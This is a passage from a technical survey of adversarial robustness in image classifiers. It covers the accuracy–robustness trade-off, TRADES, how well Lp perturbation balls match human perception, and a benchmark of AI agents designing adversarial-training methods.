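The expert reviewers considered GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive of the five agents' methods. Its training attack maximised cross-entropy plus a margin loss, and its weight update gave more importance to images that the network classified with low confidence or a small margin. It was the only agent to use the margin explicitly. Qwen 3.6 Plus combined a TRADES-style attack with extra weight on attacked images that the network misclassified. This gave the best results of the five on both CIFAR datasets and the worst on MNIST. The reviewers thought the weighting helped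 on harder problems but made training unstable on the easy one.

Lyu and colleagues report scores for a group of eight problems, including this one and others on attacks, privacy and poisoned data. On each measure, the weakest established method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50.

| Designer | Average score, eight problems |
|---|---|
| Best established methods | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5 |
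| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.2 |

All five fell short of the best human methods on average across eight problems, though one could still have succeeded on a single problem. Across the whole benchmark, the reviewers found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and rarely explained why a new part should help. Three test runs are also very few for a problem that human researchers have worked on for years, and stronger models have appeared since.

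## The loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs

PGD training makes a network worse at classifying unperturbed images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2% of unperturbed test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after PGD training. Its accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%.

This loss of accuracy can determine whether anyone uses adversarial training. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, note that a self-driving car encounters ordinary street signs far more often than altered ones, so its designer might prefer the more accurate network.

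Papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy an ordinarily trained network would have reached. Bunzel looked up that figure for nearly all of the 186 models in his comparison. The last two columns give the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and ball | Mean clean accuracy | Behind the same architecture | Behind the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
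| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The "same architecture" column is the better measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but about half of its entries use figures for a closely related architecture because nobody had published one for the exact architecture. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points. Only two robust models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

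### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which this loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

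With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This changes the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then points to the wrong class 99.87% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

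| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The formula for linear classifiers shows why adversarial training drops the weak features. A weight of 1 on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average margin but lets the attacker remove 0.06. The same weight on the strong feature adds 0.9, and the attacker can remove only 0.06.

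A better classifier cannot avoid the conflict. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs in at most 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%. When the attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95% of cases, they look exactly like the cases where the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy would be 76%.

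More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. A classifier trained without adversarial examples, using only features that correlated fairly well with the label, was robust. Adding more weakly correlated features raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

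Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) examined whether such fragile features exist in photographs and whether networks use them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes each x to make y·f(x) as low as possible. The weak features above are useful but not robustly useful.

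Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they altered another, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the first image's label. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training had good accuracy on the original test set and substantial robustness. When they built the images with an ordinarily trained network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

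Another experiment made only the fragile features useful for predicting the labels. The researchers chose a target class for each image, made a small change that led an ordinary network to predict that class, and relabelled the image with it. A slightly altered image of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. Yet a network trained on it classified the original, correctly labelled test images well.

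In one version of this experiment, every image from a given class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible animal would have learned the wrong answer for each class, so the trained network's success on the test set had to come from the small changes. This is strong evidence that fragile features carry information about photographs. It does not show that every adversarial example exploits those features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's construction of some that do not.

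### TRADES and its weight β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the balance between clean and robust accuracy into a setting. They split robust error into natural error (mistakes on unaltered inputs) and boundary error (correct answers that an attacker can flip). For the networks of Mądry and colleagues under 20-step PGD, the split is:

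| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| PGD | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss. In the form given by *SORA* (2026), it minimises

E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ],

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. It is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. The first term rewards correct answers on original images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. The attack is PGD on the divergence. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence has its minimum at the image itself and the gradient there is zero.

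Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.8, and an attack lowers this to 0.4. The first term of the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.33. With the divergence multiplied by β, the total loss is 0.56 at β = 1 and 2.23 at β = 6. A network that ignores the image and always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 for any β. This is higher than the first network's loss at β = 1 but lower at β = 6, so a large β can favour stable predictions over informative ones.

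Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points for a robust gain of only 6.0. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

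On a wide network like the one Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the PGD-trained network under the same kind of attack. Plain PGD training therefore did not achieve the best possible balance between clean and robust accuracy. Raising β to the common setting of 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.6% but reduced clean accuracy to 84.9%.

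The split does not prove that the two errors must conflict, since both could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example where they do conflict, in which points lie on a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, while one that always predicts the same label has 50%. But in this example the attacker can always move a point into a strip where the other label is correct, which a perturbation set is not supposed to allow.

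### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues argued that such a conflict is not inevitable for photographs. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If two images are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. The table shows the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

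| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

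"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If the CIFAR-10 classes really are 0.212 apart, an attacker who moves an image by 0.031 leaves it at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still assigns it to the correct class.

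The theorem assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could belong to each class, not just the training images. Yang and colleagues accept that distances in a sample do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, but they still conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic. They object that the classes in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because its normal distributions overlap.

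But a finite sample from that distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with the 10,000 weak features used earlier, the L∞ distance between two examples is the largest of 10,000 random differences, and it almost certainly exceeds 4 for every pair with opposite labels. That is more than 30 times the 0.12 needed to keep the balls apart, yet no classifier with 99% accuracy on this distribution can have robust accuracy above 19%. The large distances in image datasets are therefore weak evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new images.

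A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly, but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. Under a 10-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network could therefore be accurate and robust on the same images, and it failed mainly on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, improved both clean and robust accuracy in some cases. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

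### How limited data can cause the loss

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how robust training can hurt accuracy even when the true rule is both accurate and robust. They studied linear models with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data exactly.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), so the first weight is wrong by 1. If we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 0.5 in the second. If inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, even though the added example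 is correct. One more example that distinguishes the two weights would eliminate the error.

If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as training data grow. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks. Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite trend, with adversarial training helping clean accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, and hurting it on large ones. Both findings could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which the gap in clean accuracy first widens with more data and then closes, as long as the attacker is weak.

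They also tested self-training, the method by which Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 machine-labelled photographs, and measured robustness with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Extra images improved both the clean and robust accuracy of PGD training, but ordinary training benefited too. When both methods used the extra images, the clean-accuracy gap between them fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise, self-training with unlimited unlabelled inputs eliminates the gap.

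The loss of accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. When training used the worst of ten random rotations and shifts instead of an L∞ attacker, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Which claims survive

These replies undermine the claim that robust image classifiers must lose accuracy at the usual budgets. Much of the measured loss comes from overfitting and limited data, and better training has already recovered some of it. The 2025 transformer with the best AutoAttack score has a clean accuracy of 95.8%, slightly higher than that of the ordinary network from 2017.

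The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still holds for distributions like theirs, and nobody has shown that photographs are entirely free of the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people classify images accurately and do not notice small perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use features that small perturbations can change. A robust network may be able to reach 95% accuracy but not 99.5%, the best ordinary result in Bunzel's comparison.

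An accurate and robust classifier may exist, but that would not refute the evidence for fragile features. A network that has learned to use these features loses accuracy when adversarial training stops it from relying on them, unless it finds equally informative features to replace them.

### Attempts to narrow the gap in 2025 and 2026

The gradients from clean and attacked images can point in different directions. Many methods average the two, which can nearly cancel them. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead compute the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, they use only the clean gradient. Otherwise they add enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to raise the result's cosine with the clean gradient to the threshold.

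Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is −0.6. Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which makes little progress on clean images. The conflict-aware rule adds 1.67 times the clean gradient to the adversarial gradient, giving (1.07, 0.8), whose cosine with the clean gradient is 0.8.

On CIFAR-10, the rule raised an 18-layer network's clean accuracy from 82.4% to 86.6%. The reported gain in robustness is much larger but hard to believe. Accuracy under PGD rose from 47.0% to 74.4% at a budget of 8/255, and was still 70.3% at 32/255. Accuracy that barely falls at four times the budget is a warning sign of gradient masking. Under Auto-PGD, accuracy was only 63.0% at 8/255 and 44.6% at 32/255. The comparison network also kept 38.8% under PGD at 32/255, so the PGD test was probably too weak. A longer version of the paper, *Conflict-Aware Adversarial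 Training* (2024), includes AutoAttack in its CIFAR-100 tests, where the gains were smaller.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied which training images need the full attack. They identified images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Plausibly, fully attacking images so close to the decision boundary distorts the boundary without making the network more robust on new images. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether to give such images more or less weight.

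Training with a larger perturbation budget can lower clean accuracy much more than it improves robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, which it ranks as the best method then available on this trade-off. Raising the budget to 10/255 partway through training cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

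Other researchers combine separately trained networks. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a clean accuracy 1.2 points above the best earlier method in its comparison. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, trails the best ordinary model by 4.3 points, the smallest gap among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for the L∞ budget. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

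### Unequal losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the 790 extra errors of the PGD-trained network could be 79 in every class or nearly all in one. Yang and colleagues warn that in datasets with rare classes, a classifier could fail on a whole class with little effect on its overall score.

The construction with strong and weak features suggests why some classes might lose more accuracy than others. If the strong feature is right 99% of the time for one pair of classes but only 80% for another, giving up the weak features lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point for the first pair and 20 for the second. Classes that differ mainly in fine detail would lose the most. A 2025 survey by Li and Li, which *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites, treats fairness as a third goal in tension with accuracy and robustness.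 Yang and colleagues propose the stricter target of preserving accuracy in each class separately and resisting attacks that exploit imbalances in the data.

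## How far an Lp ball matches human similarity

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every input in the perturbation set, so it makes sense only if people would also give the same answer for all of them. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and used the L∞ ball as a natural way to do so. There was little evidence for that choice. A year earlier, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had called the L∞ norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also notice how many pixels change.

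*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with Lp norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason.

"Similar" can mean that people cannot tell two images apart, or only that they would give both the same label. Classification requires only the second kind of similarity, since a photograph of a cat with visible specks still shows a cat.

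### Neither necessary nor sufficient

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) splits the assumption that Lp distance matches human similarity into two claims. The first is that a small Lp distance is necessary for similarity, meaning that every image people find similar to the original lies inside the ball. The second is that a small distance is sufficient, meaning that people find every image inside the ball similar to the original. If the first claim is false, attackers can use harmless-looking changes that training did not cover. If the second is false, training may teach the network to keep a label that people would no longer give.

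Images that look alike can be far apart in L∞ distance, and images that look different can be closer together. A 28 by 28 image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shows both. Shifting it sideways by one pixel, with the pattern continuing at the edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, but the result still looks like the same stripes. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this changes every pixel by 1. Setting every pixel of the original to 0.5 changes each by only 0.5 but leaves a blank grey square, which an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows for any image.

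| Norm | Size of the one-pixel shift | Size of the change to grey |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 784 |
| L1 | 784 | 392 |
| L2 | 28 | 14 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.5 |

Shifting the stripes is the largest change possible under all four norms, so any ball that contains the shifted stripes also contains the grey square.

Engstrom and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted two small CIFAR-10 photographs until a network classified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. People would hardly notice the changes, but Sharif and colleagues measured L∞ distances of at least 0.87 and L2 distances of at least 15.83 from the originals, about 28 and 32 times the usual limits.

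To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw original images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as the network, at a similar distance from the originals. The researchers used labels because they thought asking people directly how similar two images look would be too vague. If separate groups label an image and its altered version differently, the two can't be similar.

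For L0, a member of the team edited handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. For the other two norms, the researchers used gradient attacks and steered them towards images that scored low on structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) to the original. The attacks targeted the two networks of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

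| Norm and data | Size of change | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Images meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Distance alone therefore did not determine what people saw. But the CIFAR-10 changes were large, with an L2 length of 6 against the usual 0.5 and an L∞ size of 0.1 against the usual 8/255, or about 0.03. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might keep people's labels intact, so the study leaves open whether the usual CIFAR-10 balls are small enough to do so.

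### What people notice

Sen and colleagues tested the stricter kind of similarity. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat and had them strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. The researchers analyzed responses from the 42 of 68 enrolled people who passed all four attention checks. If people judged changes by an Lp norm, all the barely visible changes to one photograph would have the same norm.

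One comparison tests every finite p above zero at once. If s values all change by an amount a, the Lp norm of the change is a × s^(1/p). If the norm matched human perception, two changes that alter the same number of values would become visible at the same a, whatever p is. In the cat image, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median a of 62 brightness steps out of 255. When the 288 values lay around the eyes, the median was 37. People pay attention to eyes, and an Lp norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are.

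Changing more pixels could make a change harder to see. On the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps, but noticed a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. This was perhaps because the square had a visible edge. An L∞ budget of 8/255 would allow that visible square, although the photograph would still show a panda.

Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the L3 norm came closest to human judgement, though it still varied a lot. Structural similarity and distances between a network's internal features did worse. The participants could also compare images with the original, which someone inspecting images in practice often cannot do.

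### When the right answer changes and the model's does not

The usual adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the reverse case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In what they call an invariance-based adversarial example, someone alters an image so that people give it a new label, but the model keeps the old one.

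Their extreme case is a useless classifier that gives every input the same label. No attack can change its output, so it is robust on every image it classifies correctly. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white, a cruder version of the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues' network learned. This step removes most small changes, but it would also remove a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 that turns a 1 into a 4.

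Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such images within fixed budgets in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each test digit, their program took training digits from other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the test digit. It then made the test digit more like that one, as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand.

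Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

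The usual MNIST budget is 0.3, so for about a fifth of the digits or more, the ball contains an image that people would put in another class. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that MNIST digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, because they measured distances only between images in the dataset, and people also recognise digits that the dataset does not contain.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled digits to several networks and counted how often each agreed with people. An ordinary network agreed on 33% of the digits altered by up to 0.3, while a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. At 0.4, beyond the second network's training budget, the ordinary network agreed on 51% and the PGD-trained one on 16%. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but all the robust networks they tested did worse than the ordinary one.

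### Why a larger budget can make a model worse

For each image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would put in another class. If the ball's radius ε is smaller than ε*, the label is right everywhere in the ball, but the network may still misclassify images outside it that people would put in the same class. If ε is larger than ε*, the ball includes images that people would put in another class, and the training loss penalises the network for labelling them correctly.

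Often no value of ε includes the changes that preserve what an image shows and excludes those that alter it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation, each with an L∞ size of 240/255, leave the rose hip recognisable. Another change of the same size turns it into something else. A ball that includes the first three changes also includes the fourth, and a smaller ball excludes all four.

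Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Each increase in the budget made the networks more robust in the usual sense, but also made them agree with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network.

The problem therefore also affects balls that contain no wrongly labelled images. A network's resistance to ordinary attacks drops sharply just outside the training budget, but its insensitivity to meaningful changes extends further. For instance, networks trained with a budget of 0.2 were more likely than an ordinary network to miss a change of class at 0.3 or above.

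A network with certified robustness can still be wrong when a small change alters the label people would give an image. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published network that provably keeps the original label on 87% of MNIST test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered by a program, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right.

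Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so few test images fall between classes. A network can also rely on features that survive large changes but that people don't use to recognise digits. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST even after changes of up to 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

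Tramèr and colleagues experimented only on MNIST because no network was robust to large changes on other image datasets. They expect the same problem to appear with photographs once networks become more robust. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, a change with an L2 length of 19, but random noise of the same length was imperceptible. They also note that some defences aim for L∞ robustness of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, although Tsipras and colleagues had shown that changes of that size can turn one class into another.

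### Invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

The usual budget of 8/255 is a quarter of that size, and researchers chose it so that labels would stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether they do, using the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network misclassified about 630 of these even without an attack, so the set has a higher proportion of hard images than the full test set.

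Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% below their score on the originals. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

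Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid adversarial examples directly. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like an object of another class. People could not clearly identify anything in the rest.

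The study is good evidence that invalid images exist at 8/255, but with only three participants, all of whom worked on the project, it cannot establish how common they are. The 10% estimate could be too high, because the participants also mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 originals, judging by their scores. The attack itself therefore accounts for only about six of the ten percentage points.

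The estimate could also be too low, because nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Some of those might have changed class for people while the network kept the old label, which is the invariance-based failure. AutoAttack is also designed to make the network misclassify images, and an attack designed to change the class people see could probably find more invalid images.

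The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. A plausible reason is that robust networks rely on features closer to those people use, so an attack has to change something people can see. Invalid images may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as networks improve.

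### "Exponential misalignment"

An Lp ball covers only the inputs close to a real image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed that threshold.

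They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main directions, their measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 3. If only two directions vary, with variances of 4 and 1, the result is 25/17, or about 1.5, because the first direction has most of the variance.

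| CIFAR-10 images, one class | Participation ratio, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 |
| Inputs an ordinary network is confident about | about 3,060 |
| Inputs the most robust networks are confident about | about 250 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it causes adversarial examples because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change can move the image into it. Their data from 18 networks fit this idea, since networks with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy and random noise had to change more before they became confident. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks showed a recognisable dog, deer or horse.

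These figures may not compare networks with people well. No people took part, and the photographs in the dataset stand in for human judgement. People can also recognise a dog in a drawing or a badly faded print, so the set of images they would call a dog is larger than the dataset's set of dog photographs.

The sampling method may also inflate the figures for ordinary networks. Pure random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072, so if a network needs only a slight change to the noise to become confident, its samples will have a ratio almost as high. The dimension and the distance from noise are therefore not independent evidence. The threshold also excludes many test images that robust networks classify correctly, because these networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%.

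Even so, the drop from about 3,060 to about 250 is large, and none of the networks had been explicitly trained to lower this number. Training on small balls around photographs seems to have made the networks respond somewhat more like people to inputs far from any photograph.

### The ball as a first test

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that limiting perturbation size has made the problem contrived. Many systems run with nobody watching the inputs, so an attacker doesn't need to hide a change. Borji would rather researchers look for models that also withstand visible changes, rotation and blur.

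That is a good reason to want more than robustness in an Lp ball, but the ball is still useful as a first test. It is precise, since anyone can check whether an image lies inside it by comparing pixel values. An exact measure of human similarity would be very hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that always places images of the same class closer than images of other classes would itself solve the classification problem. With such a distance, anyone could label a new image by its nearest labelled example, without training a network. Muthukumar and colleagues, who propose a different measure, call the Lp ball a natural starting point because it is easy to compute and to project onto.

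Some norms also preserve labels better than others. In the slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a handwritten 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 moves it 8.4 in L2, but people can usually still read it. L∞ matches human judgment better here, since the two digits are 0.996 apart and the change to every pixel measures only 0.3.

If the ball is small enough to contain only valid images, withstanding every change inside it is also a necessary condition for robustness. A model that labelled every recognisable image as people do would pass this test, so any failure is a real error. A model that passes may still fail outside the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues criticise Lp robustness but still call it a useful benchmark task. Mądry and colleagues had described robustness to well-defined attackers as a "stepping stone", and wrote that finding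 more comprehensive notions of similarity was an important direction for future research.

On CIFAR-10, the test still finds many real errors. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network was right on 79.49% of the remaining 9,273 under attack. It got the other 1,902 wrong, even though those images still fit their labels. The researchers estimate that people would be right on 96.46% of the 9,273, again assuming that people make no mistakes on the images the network got right.

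## Perturbations outside the training ball and wider perturbation sets

An attacker can use perturbations outside the ball that a network was trained on. Large changes to a few pixels, a slight rotation or artificial fog can all leave the correct label unchanged, but training on L∞ perturbations does not cover them. Researchers have measured how much robustness carries over to such changes and have tried training on wider sets that include them.

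### Why two norms can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to perturbations in one norm can rule out robustness to perturbations in another. They used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones (10,000 in the earlier example). In that example, an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse all the weak features but barely moves the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, but the same budget would barely change the average of the weak features.

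| Classifier | Accuracy under L∞, 0.06 | Accuracy under L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the weak features' average | 0.13% | 99.86% |

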